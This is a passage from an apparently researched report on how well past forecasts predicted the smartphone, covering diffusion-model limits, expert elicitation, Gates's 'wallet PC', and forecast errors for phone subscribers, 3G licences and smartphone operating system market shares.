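which here is about 12.1 years after launch, with sales of about 10 million a year. If *q* is 0.5 instead, the peak comes in about year 10.2, at nearly 13 million. Estimates of *q* for past products mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.5, so someone who borrows a value from a similar product could easily be two years out on the peak.

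Raising the ceiling from 100 million to a billion while keeping *p* and *q* fixed multiplies every sales figure by ten but doesn't change when sales peak. The forecaster has to estimate the ceiling, and early sales are a poor guide to it. For example, two products with a *q* of 0.4 can both start out selling 300,000 a year even if one has a ceiling of 100 million and the other has a ceiling of a billion and a *p* one tenth as large.

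| Years since launch | Total buyers, ceiling of 100 million | Total buyers, ceiling of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 million | 1.7 million |
| 5 | 4.6 million | 4.8 million |
| 8 | 15 million | 17 million |
| 10 | 29 million | 39 million |
| 15 | 76 million | 233 million |
| 20 | 96 million | 692 million |

After five years, the two totals differ by about 3%. GSMA revised its own count of mobile internet users for 2022 by more than that.

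When analysts estimate the ceiling from sales data, the result is often close to the number of people who have already bought, according to Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*. The market therefore tends to look nearly full no matter when the model is fitted. The estimate of *q* also tends to fall as later years of data are added. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction, depending on whether the adoption curve leans towards early or late buyers. Forecasters can't correct for a known bias, because its direction depends on the shape of the whole curve, which they can't see yet.

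Better statistical methods can improve early forecasts only up to a point. In *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved a limit that applies even when the Bass model is exactly right and the forecaster sees every purchase and already knows the other coefficients. For a product that spreads almost entirely by imitation, no unbiased estimate can reliably determine the ceiling on total adoption until at least two-thirds of the time to peak sales has passed. If sales peak in year twelve, that means waiting until about year eight. The wait is shorter for products that many people buy without imitating others. Baek and colleagues found the same pattern in sales data from Amazon.

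The rate of imitation is much easier to learn, so someone watching the first few years of a new product can work out how fast it is spreading long before they know how many people will eventually adopt it.

The limit applies to a forecaster who has only the sales figures. Baek and colleagues note that an informed assumption about the size of the market can overcome it, and the obvious source for that assumption is a reference class, a set of similar past cases. The National Research Council describes a structured way of using one. Experts, ideally at least five, list past cases before considering how similar they are, then rate the similarity. An administrator then derives the forecast by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the outcome of the closest case. The forecast still depends on which cases the experts think of. For an early smartphone, a comparison with pocket organisers would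 put the market's ceiling in the tens of millions, while a comparison with ordinary mobile phones would put it in the billions.

The Bass model has two further weaknesses when applied to a platform. It covers only first purchases, while most phones sold in a mature market replace older ones. It also holds the number of potential buyers fixed, but cheaper handsets and better complementary products attract people who would never have bought the original product.

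### Asking experts for probabilities

The RAND panel gave dates, while *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) tested expert elicitation in which people state probabilities. In 1988 and 1997, 47 forecasters in total estimated how likely each of a list of countries was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether various borders would change, through secession or otherwise. The last forecasts came due in 2022. The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better.

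| Topic and horizon | Share of events that happened | Always predicting "no change" | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

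Specialists were clearly better than the others at forecasting nuclear weapons. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the others gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no advantage on borders, where errors grew with the horizon about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. Both groups were still more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, even 25 years out.

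These results show that some 25-year forecasts can be informative, but not that this is common. The experts' success on nuclear weapons depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and a new consumer technology is much harder to forecast. On the other hand, the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. More time and a finer scale might have produced better forecasts.

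Averaging the group's probabilities helped here as well. The average was more accurate than most members' forecasts, and its advantage over a typical member was largest for forecasts 25 years ahead.

Many of the forecasters also underestimated how much small yearly risks add up, a mistake that is easy to avoid. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at some point in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Those who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more mostly raised it too little for longer horizons. A company that thinks a platform shift is unlikely in any given year could make the same mistake in its ten-year plan.

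### Deep knowledge or one big idea

Luu concluded that knowledge of the subject separated good forecasters from bad ones. The futurists with the worst scores applied one or two big ideas to everything, often with only a casual understanding of the field. The better forecasters knew their field in detail and had learned from earlier mistakes. Luu's examples include Yegge, who worked at Amazon and then Google, and Microsoft's early leaders, who gave no clear dates in their predictions but ranked the importance of different technologies very well.

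Kurzweil's main idea was that growth accelerates. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which can't continue forever. American gains were, if anything, slowing. Plotting the figures would have produced a less dramatic but more accurate forecast.

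For chips, the trend was real. Around 2000, transistors were shrinking even faster than Moore's law implied, and Kurzweil took this as a sign that growth was speeding up. Engineers saw the same trend but also knew what was causing it. Luu, who followed the industry at the time, recalls that they widely expected the spurt to be temporary and expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

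This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, though not the futurists, and says this could bias the comparison. People with deep knowledge whose forecasts failed are much less likely to come to mind. Mullins's experts presumably knew their subjects too. The two findings are compatible if knowledge helps more with forecasting the next stage of a business the forecaster works in than with listing breakthroughs for the next half-century.

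### Which method can reach which part of a forecast

| Part of the forecast | Best available method | What the forecaster has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the platform will exist | Expert elicitation, checked against cost trends | People who know what the technology can do |
| When it will arrive | Trend extrapolation | A long cost record, and the price at which people will buy |
| How many people will use it | Bass model | Several years of sales, and a ceiling taken from similar cases |
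| Which firms will profit | Expert judgment, with no good record behind it | A view on what will keep rivals out |
| How life and markets will change | Scenarios, with a modest record | Ideas about what others will build |

To get a date from a cost trend, a forecaster needs a threshold. Suppose a device would sell widely at $200 but would cost $10,000 to make today. If its cost falls as fast as that of transistors did, it will reach $200 in about eight years. If the cost turns out to be twice what the trend predicted, it will reach $200 less than a year and a half later than forecast. For a technology whose cost falls by 5% a year, the same error would cause a delay of 14 years. This may partly explain why forecasts about computing did so well in Albright's study. Farmer and Lafond found that slowly improving technologies also have steadier costs, so the real difference is smaller. The $200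 is usually the least certain number in the calculation, because someone has to guess what people will pay for a thing they have never used.

Forecasters can also extend trends in market share, but doing so more or less guarantees a prediction that the current leaders will stay ahead. That prediction is reasonable in most years and for most industries. It can't help anyone judge whether a platform shift will displace an incumbent, because shares only start to move once the shift is under way.

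The effects of a new platform are even harder to forecast. In 2000, forecasters had no historical data on photo-sharing or app-store revenue to extrapolate, and the Bass model needs a product that is already on sale. A scenario writer could have described either business, but only after coming up with the idea for it.

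## Who foresaw the smartphone, and what did they expect of it?

People in the computer industry described something very like a smartphone more than a decade before Apple sold one. By early 2008, most experts in a large survey expected the phone to become the main way most of the world went online. So not everybody missed the smartphone, but the early descriptions were much more accurate about what the device would do than about when people would buy it, how many would, and which companies would sell it.

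### The wallet PC

The best-known early description is the "wallet PC" in *The Road Ahead*, a 1995 bestseller by the chairman of Microsoft. *The Future According To Bill Gates* (Gates, 1995), a newspaper extract from the book, describes a wallet-sized device that would replace the things people already carried, such as keys, cash, a camera, a map, a pager and a cellular phone. It would handle email, play games, hold thousands of family photos and give spoken directions to drivers. Its owner could ask for the nearest Chinese restaurant that was still open, send five dollars to a child, walk through an airport gate without showing a ticket, or browse during a dull meeting. Simple models would have little more than a small screen and a microphone, while a very sophisticated one might cost $1,000 or more.

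An ordinary phone now does nearly all of this. In a February 1996 newspaper column, *Pcs May Be The Wallets Of The Future*, Gates added that the device might check its owner's thumbprint and that the authorities could disable a stolen one by sending it a signal. Both features later became standard in some form. Gates also expected wallet PCs to have no keyboards and to understand speech or handwriting. He was right that physical keys would disappear, but most people type on an on-screen keyboard instead.

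Gates also gave a rough date in the column, where he expected the wallet PC to become popular "by early next decade". If we take that to mean 2002, he was forecasting six years ahead, and Mullins's 30% window would have closed around the end of 2003. Japan came closest to meeting that deadline. By then, tens of millions of people there were using email and simple internet services on their phones, and phones that people could use to pay in shops went on sale in 2004. Elsewhere the forecast was roughly a decade too early.

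Gates described features that would vary by model, as they did on cameras, rather than programs that other companies would write after the owner had bought the device. The wallet PC was also one of many machines in the book. In another passage, included in Elon University's collection of old predictions about the internet, Gates listed devices resembling televisions, PCs and telephones, with wallet-sized devices as a separate kind. A reader could have expected a house full of information appliances, with none dominant.

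GeekWire's *The Road Ahead at 30* (2025) found that most of the book's misses were about human behaviour. Few people want to watch a live video of a florist arranging their flowers, or to check online which vending machine stocks their favourite drink, though both are now possible. Peter Rinearson, one of Gates's two co-authors and so hardly a neutral judge, told GeekWire that the wallet PC vision was "spot on". He also volunteered that, although they had written about how good it would be when anyone could reach an audience, he did not think they had considered enough how corrosive that might be.

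Rinearson also recalled that the word "internet" appeared only a couple of times in the 1995 hardback, which described an "information highway" instead. The authors rewrote whole chapters for the paperback a year later and added 20,000 words. Gates had described in some detail a device that was twelve years away, but his account of the network it would use was out of date within months.

### What Microsoft's leaders told each other

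The idea of a pocket computer had been around at Microsoft for several years by then. Neowin's *1991 design for smartphone by ex-Microsoft CTO revealed* reports that Nathan Myhrvold, who later became the company's chief technology officer, submitted a design for a "digital wallet" in 1991. According to Neowin, its casing and user interface looked much like a modern smartphone's. Myhrvold was Gates's other co-author, and both the digital wallet and the wallet PC came from a small group of colleagues who read each other's memos, so they are not independent predictions.

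The pocket device played only a small part in their plans, as one of those memos shows. *Road Kill on the Information Highway* (Myhrvold, 1993) discusses the industries that digital networks would destroy for more than twenty-five pages, but mentions the digital wallet and the "smart phone" only in passing, usually in lists with PCs and interactive televisions. Myhrvold expected people to use the network at first mainly for films on demand, games and video calls, mostly over wires into their homes.

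Myhrvold's prediction about the PC has held up much better. He expected cheap consumer devices connected to the network to start with jobs that PCs did badly. They would sell in far larger numbers, improve faster, and eventually become cheaper and more powerful than PCs, just as PCs had overtaken mainframes. The companies that owned the new devices' software standards would win, and the PC industry would be no more able to prevent this than the mainframe makers had been. Myhrvold imagined a box connected to a television rather than a phone, but his prediction is otherwise a fair outline of how Apple's and Google's systems took over from Windows as the most widely used platforms.

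Some of the memo's predictions about effects were good too. Myhrvold argued that newspapers would lose their classified advertisements because finding a used car or a job is a search problem, which computers handle better than printed pages. He expected police officers to wear video cameras. He also thought people would eventually carry devices that could record everything they said and did, and that in twenty years they might be suspicious of anyone who refused.

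Microsoft's leaders rarely dated their predictions, as Luu noted, but Myhrvold dated a few. While urging colleagues to take exponential growth seriously, he predicted that computer memory would cost $1 to $2 per gigabyte by 2000. The actual price that year was around $1,000, which suggests that he could be right about where a trend led but far too optimistic about how fast it would get there.

In May 1995, six months before *The Road Ahead* came out, Gates sent his executives the memo "The Internet Tidal Wave", which Petri's *20 Years Later* (2015) reprints. He gave the internet "the highest level of importance" and discussed how PCs would connect to it by ordinary modem, ISDN (a faster digital phone line) and television cable. Some internet enthusiasts wanted to build a device that cost far less than a PC and was just powerful enough to browse the web, which Gates called a "scary possibility".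 They had already approached the chip maker Intel and concluded that it had no interest in a low-cost device.

Gates therefore described the pocket computer to the public at about the time he was organising his company around the PC. The two were consistent, because a product that might become popular in seven years is a poor reason to neglect one that is selling now. But this makes a vivid prediction in a book weak evidence of what its author was willing to invest in.

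Other industry leaders disagreed about how large the market would be. In July 1992, *The New York Times* reported on wireless "personal communicators" (excerpted in Afflictor's *An Executive Carrying A Personal Communicator Could Send And Receive Electronic Mail*). John Sculley, the head of Apple, said the devices could be "the mother of all markets", while Andrew Grove of Intel called the idea of one in every pocket "a pipe dream driven by greed". Sculley was right in the long run, but Grove would have looked like the better forecaster for about the next ten years.

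### Weiser's disappearing computers

Mark Weiser, who led computer science research at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, wanted computers to become less noticeable. He argued in *The Computer for the 21st Century*, a 1991 article in *Scientific American*, that the most profound technologies disappear into everyday life. In what he called "ubiquitous computing", people would be surrounded by networked machines in three sizes: pocket-sized "tabs", page-sized "pads", and wall-sized "boards". According to a columnist for rabble.ca, Weiser imagined a hundred computers in every room.

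Tabs and pads resemble phones and tablets in size, and phones now do some of the tabs' jobs, such as keeping a calendar and tracking their user's location. But people were meant to use tabs and pads very differently. *The Computer for the 21st Century* calls the "personal computer" a misplaced idea, because computers should belong to the surroundings and not to individuals. Pads were to be like scrap paper, which anyone could pick up and put down again.

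Weiser considered a device close to the smartphone. He wrote that even the most powerful notebook computer, with access to a worldwide information network, would focus attention on a single box, and he compared it to owning just one very important book. The smartphone is a single box that takes up hours of its owner's attention. Ubiquitous computing did arrive, less noticeably, in contactless cards, thermostats and car keys. Weiser was also partly arguing for how computing ought to develop, so it would be harsh to judge the whole article a failed forecast.

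### The experts of 2008

Pew Research Center's *Scenario 1* (2008) reports a survey by Pew's internet project and Elon University. Respondents said whether they mostly agreed or mostly disagreed with a paragraph describing 2020, in which the mobile phone had significant computing power and was the primary internet connection for most people in the world, and the only one for a majority. Among 578 experts, 77% mostly agreed, as did 81% of all 1,196 respondents.

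The scenario described a big change from 2007, when about 1.2 billion of the world's 6.6 billion people used the internet and only about 11% of mobile phones could connect to it.

Still, Pew Research Center acknowledged that the survey's sample wasn't random, so no one can calculate a margin of error, and that its researchers wrote the scenario to provoke responses, not as a formal forecast. Respondents who thought the scenario 55% likely would have ticked the same box as those who were certain of it. People answered the survey about six months after the iPhone went on sale, and several mentioned the phone, so the results can't show what experts would have said in 2000 or even 2005.

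The scenario also combined several predictions in one question. It included low prices, common technical standards across the world's operators, and success "on many levels" for schemes such as One Laptop per Child, which supplied cheap computers to schoolchildren in poor countries. It also included a forecast that at least half of all internet users would come from the poorer three-quarters of humanity, up from 30% in 2005. Some people agreed with the scenario overall but doubted part of it, most often the common standards. Others misread it. Cheryl Langdon-Orr, who was active in internet governance, objected that she hoped far more than 50% of the world would be online, but the 50% was the share of internet users who would come from the poorer countries.

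The written comments suggest that many who agreed had a modest device in mind. In the signed comments in Elon University's *The 2008 Survey*, one technology writer expected phone users to make simple business transactions and keep in touch with family, but do little web surfing or social networking. A network architect expected them to look up fish prices and small loans. Another respondent agreed that the phone's low price would make it the main connection, but thought people would still prefer a computer. These people were right about how widely phones would spread, but some would probably have been surprised that well-off people use their phones even when they have a laptop in front of them.

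Those who disagreed wrote mostly about screens, keyboards and bandwidth. A New York University specialist in telecommunications law could not foresee mobile networks with enough capacity for data services and live video, short of a technological breakthrough. One of the anonymous respondents in Elon University's *The 2008 Survey* wrote that even the iPhone's screen was too small for regular internet use. Peter Eckart, who worked in public health in Illinois, thought the phone would need to project a display of at least 15 inches. A few people objected that the phone itself would be obsolete by 2020. (Both Pew and Elon printed only a selection of the comments, so we can't tell how common each reason was.)

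The phones of 2008 did have these limits, but the dissenters wrongly expected them to last. The first iPhone had a 3.5-inch screen, while a typical new phone in 2020 had a screen larger than six inches. One respondent had written that phones would not become the primary connection unless they got bigger. Networks became fast enough for video, and at home many phones use Wi-Fi fed by a wired line, much as Eckart expected. The dissenters were also right that people would keep using larger screens for spreadsheets and long documents.

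The outturn depends on which part of the scenario we check.

| Prediction for 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The phone is the primary connection for most people | Probably right for people who were online |
| It is the only connection for a majority of the world's people | Wrong |
| Operators share common standards | Largely right, because nearly all of them adopted the same 4G standard |
| The poorer three-quarters of humanity make up at least half of internet users | Right |
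| One Laptop per Child and similar schemes succeed on many levels | Mostly wrong, since the project shipped only a few million laptops |

For the second row, GSMA reports that 51% of the world's people were online with their own mobile device in 2020. Hundreds of millions of them also had a computer, so those with only a phone can't have been a majority of humanity.

The same 51% is enough to check the prediction about poorer users. Even if everyone in the richest quarter of the world's population had been online, they would have accounted for only 25 of those 51 percentage points. The other three-quarters must therefore have accounted for at least 26, just over half.

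That prediction was cautious. The poorer countries' share of internet users had risen from 5% in 1997 to 30% in 2005, and a straight line through those two points reaches 50% in about 2011. Some respondents still thought 50% by 2020 was too high.

### What the public expected

None of this shows what the general public expected. All 1,196 of Pew's respondents had a stake in the internet. The 618 who did not count as experts were a little more confident than the experts, and about 85% of them agreed with the scenario (calculated from the published percentages). They worked in or around the technology business, or studied it, and a random sample of households might have answered quite differently.

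Evidence about what ordinary people expected before the iPhone is less direct. Gates wrote in his 1996 column that when he talked about the wallet PC, some people worried about its security and others asked whether anyone was making one. One reader feared that muggers would force people to empty their bank accounts in the street. People who write to a newspaper columnist about computers are not typical, but at least one could picture the device well enough to think of a crime that now happens.

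Ordinary mobile phones sold by the billion while pocket computers sold poorly, but this was weak evidence of whether people would want a good pocket computer, because the ones available were expensive and had slow connections. Evans recalls that pocket organisers cost $500 or more and attracted few normal consumers, and that getting one online could take a radio card costing over $100. The average phone app sold at one point for $20.90.

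### What was still missing in 2001

The table sets each part of Evans's reconstructed 2001 forecast beside the closest statement from the 1990s texts above.

| What a correct forecast in 2001 would have said | Closest statement from the 1990s |
|---|---|
| The devices will take ten years to reach the mass market | Gates expected popularity in the early 2000s |
| They will do everything in the concept videos | Gates listed most of the functions |
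| Billions of people will use them | Myhrvold expected cheap devices to far outsell PCs, but gave no figure |
| They will be fast, general-purpose computers on the open internet | Myhrvold expected them to become more powerful than PCs |
| Mobile operators will get none of the new business | Myhrvold expected cheap calls to squeeze carriers, but thought the new networks could put them at the centre of the digital world |
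| Samsung and Apple will be the only phone makers to earn much | None |

Much of this forecast was already in print or in Microsoft's files by 1996, but no single author had all of it. A reader in 2001 would have had no obvious way to tell Myhrvold's good predictions from his bad ones, such as interactive television.

The investors Evans advised kept asking him to name the "killer app" for 3G, the one service that would make people pay for the faster networks. He now thinks this was the wrong question, because people simply wanted the internet in their pocket. The correct forecast would also have sounded odd in ways that had little to do with technology. A forecaster would have had to predict that phones would be hundreds of times more powerful than a 2001 desktop PC, and that their owners would not mind a battery that lasted only a day. AOL's business model, which kept subscribers inside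 one company's selection of services, would also have had to collapse, and few people expected that even on desktop computers.

Evans himself foresaw some of what happened. In 2001 he was telling clients that operating systems and control of the customer would matter, and he showed them his iPod as a sign that a company would not always need experience in mobile networks to make a phone. He did not buy Apple shares, and he doubts he could have persuaded many people of the full forecast even if he had thought of it.

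## How wrong were the forecasts of phone sales and of the winning companies?

For most of the 1980s and 1990s, forecasters greatly underestimated how many people would buy mobile phones. Around 2000, many of them overestimated demand for mobile data. The ratios below divide the actual result by the forecast, so 2 means that the result was twice the forecast. Forecasts of total sales a few years ahead were often tolerable, but some forecasts of which companies would make those sales were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

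### Subscribers

The first commercial American cellular network opened in Chicago in October 1983. Gregson's *Cellular licenses* reports that it was projected to have 7,000 to 10,000 subscribers in its first year and received 4,000 to 5,000 orders within a week. In Los Angeles the next year, about 15,000 people signed up in six months, nearly twice the initial estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Cords, No Wires, No Limits* (1990).

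Some early forecasts were much closer. Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, cites a survey of 27 new systems. After six months, the systems had 14% more subscribers than their operators had forecast. In the middle-sized markets, subscriber numbers were 3% below forecast.

The errors were larger over longer horizons. Many early estimates put the number of American subscribers in 1990 below 1 million, according to a 1999 trade newspaper history of the industry reprinted in *#TBT* (Hill, 2020). In late 1993, analysts were joking about those estimates while forecasting 25 million subscribers by 1997. The actual number was 55.3 million, according to industry figures in TWICE.

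| Forecast | Made in | Number forecast | Outturn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US subscribers, 1990 | Early 1980s | Under 1 million | About 5.3 million | Over 5 |
| US subscribers, 1997 | 1993 | 25 million | 55.3 million | 2.2 |
| World subscribers, end of 2000 | 1995 | 400–800 million | About 740 million | 0.9–1.9 |
| US digital subscribers, 2003 | About 1998 | 124 million | Over 125 million | Over 1 |

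The 1993 forecast is the hardest to excuse, because extending the recent trend would have been more accurate. The United States already had 13 million subscribers, so reaching 25 million in four years required growth of only about 18% a year. Sheth and Sisodia, two marketing professors writing in about 1994, put the industry's growth at 32% in 1992 and 46% in 1993. Four more years at the lower rate would have produced about 40 million subscribers, and at the higher rate about 59 million.

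The early forecasters assumed that only 1% or 2% of people would ever want a mobile phone. In Bass model terms, they set the market ceiling far too low. Davis traces the 2% figure to a trial that AT&T, then America's dominant telephone company, began in Chicago in 1979 with 2,000 customers. The trial could only measure demand for an expensive car phone, and phones later became handheld and much cheaper. Sheth and Sisodia report that a handheld phone cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s and that the cheapest models cost less than $100 ten years later. The average monthly bill fell from $197 to about $70.

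Other countries had similar trouble. Australia's national operator underestimated uptake for several years after its 1987 launch, as Corner (2013) recalls.

The forecast for the world was much more accurate. Shosteck (1995), in *The Continuing Expansion of World Wireless Subscribers*, started from 54.9 million subscribers at the end of 1994 and applied growth rates of 35% to 50% a year. The highest rate, the average since 1991, gave 625 million by the end of 2000. Actual growth was about 54% a year. Shosteck's wider range of 400 to 800 million included the actual total, but he thought such numbers plausible because he expected poorer countries to use radio links in place of fixed telephone lines, whereas nearly all the new subscribers bought mobile phones.

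The forecast of digital subscribers in Microwave Journal's *The Commercial Market* came true about a year early. At the end of 2002, the United States had 141.8 million mobile subscribers, of whom about 88% used digital services, according to Converge Digest. The same market study found "negligible interest" in text messages, but within a few years Americans were sending billions of them a month.

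### The story about McKinsey and AT&T

The best-known bad forecast about phones is the one the consultancy McKinsey supposedly gave AT&T. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* reports that McKinsey predicted in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile subscribers by 2000, and that AT&T decided the business had little future. The FCC, the American communications regulator, counted 109.5 million subscribers in December 2000, about 122 times the forecast.

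Sources differ on who made the forecast of 900,000. It was in print by August 1993, when AT&T agreed to buy McCaw Cellular, the country's largest mobile operator. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* said that "a consultant's study" with this forecast had "apparently" persuaded AT&T's executives to play down mobile phones, but did not name the consultant. About a year later, Sheth and Sisodia attributed the forecast to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Covell's *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc* describes it as AT&T's projection in a document filed with the FCC, which Craig McCaw, then a cable television owner, found in 1981. Windley's *Wayne Perry* (2004) reports a talk in which a board member of AT&T Wireless said that AT&T had expected up to a million subscribers, with no mention of a consultant.

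*The Economist* named McKinsey in October 1999 and described the 900,000 as a forecast for the whole world. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (So What?, 2024) repeats that version. Under that version, the ratio would be about 820.

None of these accounts quotes the study. They could all be describing one document, if a consultant wrote it for Bell Labs, and AT&T then filed it with the regulator. There is fairly good evidence that AT&T had a forecast of about 900,000 for the United States, but only weak evidence that McKinsey produced it. The forecast is also oddly low, given that AT&T's own Chicago trial pointed to 2% of the population, or more than 4 million people.

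AT&T's low opinion of the market is better documented than the number. Richard Snyder, who ran its cellular systems unit, told the Los Angeles Times in 1990 that the company had thought of mobile phones as "an interesting little business" and had been "dead wrong".

AT&T kept pursuing mobile phone licences after 1980, contrary to the popular story that it abandoned them that year. In 1979 the company offered to build 35 systems covering 70 cities within five years, according to Davis, and in 1982 its subsidiary won the first licences. It lost them on 1 January 1984, when an antitrust settlement broke up AT&T and assigned mobile service to the new regional telephone companies. A low forecast may have made AT&T less willing to fight for the licences during the break-up.

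According to Covell, the forecast that supposedly put AT&T off persuaded McCaw to enter the business. At the average 1985 bill, 900,000 subscribers would have brought in about $2.1 billion a year. This was an enormous market for McCaw, whose cable company had annual revenue of $5 million, while AT&T's revenue was in the tens of billions. McCaw bought licences for as little as $4.50 per resident of the area they covered, and used AT&T's data to convince banks to lend against the licences.

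### Mobile data and the 3G licences

European operators paid €110 billion for 3G spectrum in 2000, betting on future profits. Evans recalls that the first 3G phones "that weren't bricks" reached Europe only in 2005, and that data services started to become interesting in 2007.

A delay like this is very costly. Suppose the operators wanted a 10% yearly return and expected the same extra profit every year from 2003 to 2020, roughly when the licences would expire. To justify paying €110 billion for the licences, they would have needed about €16 billion a year, before counting the cost of building the networks. If those yearly profits began in 2008 instead, the licences would have been worth only about €59 billion in 2000. The operators could have been right about the eventual size of the market and still paid almost twice what the licences were worth.

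Two of the six firms that paid about €8.4 billion each for German 3G licences in 2000 never opened a 3G network. That auction raised €50.8 billion in total, while a 2010 auction of more than twice as much spectrum raised €4.4 billion.

But auction prices probably overstate what the typical executive expected, because the most optimistic bidders tend to win. An incumbent may also pay more than the new business is worth because it fears losing its existing customers.

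Published forecasts were optimistic too. Strategy Analytics (2001), a market research firm, expected worldwide mobile data revenue to reach $450 billion by 2010, with entertainment earning more than messaging. Gartner, another research firm, later put the 2010 figure at $257 billion, or 57% of the forecast, and messaging was still the largest part of it. App sales and mobile advertising were worth only a few billion dollars each that year, so including them would barely change the percentage.

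McKinsey overestimated how quickly people would switch their calls to mobile phones. In *Winning the Landline vs Mobile Battle*, Langley, Sabert and Timoni (2000) criticised most analysts' forecasts as little more than extrapolated trends, and built a simulation of the European market. In the model, landline companies that lost customers had to spread their costs over fewer calls, which made landlines a worse deal and drove away more customers. In nearly every scenario, 65–75% of residential calls moved to mobile networks within three to five years. In Britain, mobile phones carried only about a third of all call minutes in 2005, roughly half the forecast share, and did not overtake landlines until about 2011.

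The forecast got the direction right, but many households kept a landline because their broadband ran over it. Langley and colleagues expected internet traffic to be a "lifeline" for landline companies, but their published base case for the voice market left data out.

### What people said about the iPhone in 2007

Many of the famous predictions about the iPhone came from people who sold or wrote about existing phones. Technology Liberation Front, a policy blog, quotes several of these predictions as evidence that innovation is unpredictable. Ed Colligan, head of the pocket organiser company Palm, said in late 2006 that "PC guys are not going to just figure this out."

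Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, laughed at the iPhone's price in January 2007 and said that the phone "doesn't appeal to business customers because it doesn't have a keyboard". His objection to the price was reasonable. The iPhone cost $499 or $599 with a contract, and Apple cut the more expensive model to $399 within ten weeks of its release. A new model cost $199 with a contract from July 2008.

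In April 2007 Ballmer told *USA Today* that there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting significant market share. People usually leave out the rest of his answer, in which he said that Apple might make a lot of money and might get 2% or 3% of all phones sold. The iPhone's share was about 2% in 2009 and 3% in 2010, so his forecast was accurate for a few years. By 2015 the share was about 12%, four to six times his figure. Ballmer also said he would rather have Microsoft's software on 60%, 70% or 80% of phones, which was much less accurate as a forecast.

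The columnist John Dvorak wrote in March 2007 that Apple should "pull the plug" on the iPhone. He argued that the handset business was mature and consolidating, with "probably two players dominating everything, Nokia Corp. and Motorola Inc." Those two companies sold just over half of the world's phones that year. Two companies did come to earn most of the profit from smartphones, but they were Apple and Samsung. By the end of 2013, Nokia and Motorola had both agreed to sell their phone businesses.

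Matthew Lynn of Bloomberg called the iPhone a "luxury bauble" in January 2007 and expected it to have little effect on Nokia or Motorola. He thought Apple was late, would struggle to get along with mobile operators, and was mainly defending the iPod against phones that played music. He was probably right about the iPod, but a defensive product can still succeed.

Charles Golvin of the research firm Forrester said the iPhone would not "substantially alter the fundamental structure and challenges of the mobile industry". He was partly right about the operators, which still own the networks and bill customers monthly, but wrong about the handset makers and about who controlled the software on a phone. The business scholar Clayton Christensen expected the iPhone to fail.

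Apple's own forecast was cautious. The company aimed to sell 10 million iPhones in 2008, about 1% of the phone market, and had reached that number by October (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008, *Dumb iPhone predictions*). It sold about 13.7 million that year, 1.4 times its target. Elmer-DeWitt's article is a collection of bad predictions, so the regular forecasts of research firms are better evidence of what most observers expected.

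### Forecasts of operating system shares

Gartner and its rival IDC count phone sales and publish forecasts for the industry. In October 2009, Gartner forecast each operating system's share of smartphone sales in 2012.

| System | Share in 2012, Gartner's 2009 forecast | Outturn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian (mainly Nokia) | 39% | About 3% | 0.08 |
| Android | 14.5% | 66% | 4.6 |
| iPhone | 13.7% | 19% | 1.4 |
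| Windows | 12.8% | 2.5% | 0.2 |
| BlackBerry | 12.5% | 5% | 0.4 |

This forecast was bolder than it now looks, because Android had only about 4% of the market in 2009 and Gartner expected it to rise to second place. The forecast also implied total sales of about 520 million smartphones in 2012. Actual sales were 680 million, or 1.3 times the forecast, so Gartner was fairly close on the size of the market but wrong about the leader.

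In September 2010, Gartner and IDC both still forecast that Symbian would lead the smartphone market in 2014. Gartner predicted a share of 30.2% for Symbian and 29.6% for Android, while IDC predicted 32.9% and 24.6%. Android overtook Symbian in quarterly sales within about four months. In 2014, Android's share was about 81%, which was 2.7 times Gartner's forecast and 3.3 times IDC's, and Symbian had almost disappeared.

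In February 2011, Nokia announced that it would replace Symbian with Microsoft's Windows Phone. The firms revised their forecasts again that spring.

| System | Share in 2015, Gartner forecast | Share in 2015, IDC forecast | Outturn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 48.8% | 45.4% | About 81% | 1.7–1.8 |
| Windows | 19.5% | 20.9% | About 2% | 0.1 |
| iPhone | 17.2% | 15.3% | About 16% | 0.9–1.0 |
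| BlackBerry | 11.1% | 13.7% | About 0.3% | 0.02–0.03 |

The iPhone forecasts were very accurate. The Windows forecasts assumed that a large share of Nokia's customers would stay with the company when it switched to Windows, but most of them bought Android phones. Gartner's forecast of total sales was again too low by a factor of 1.3, at 1.1 billion phones against actual sales of 1.4 billion.

The two firms' agreement on Windows was weak evidence that they were right. Both were using the same announcement and the same history of Nokia's sales, so they were likely to make the same mistake.

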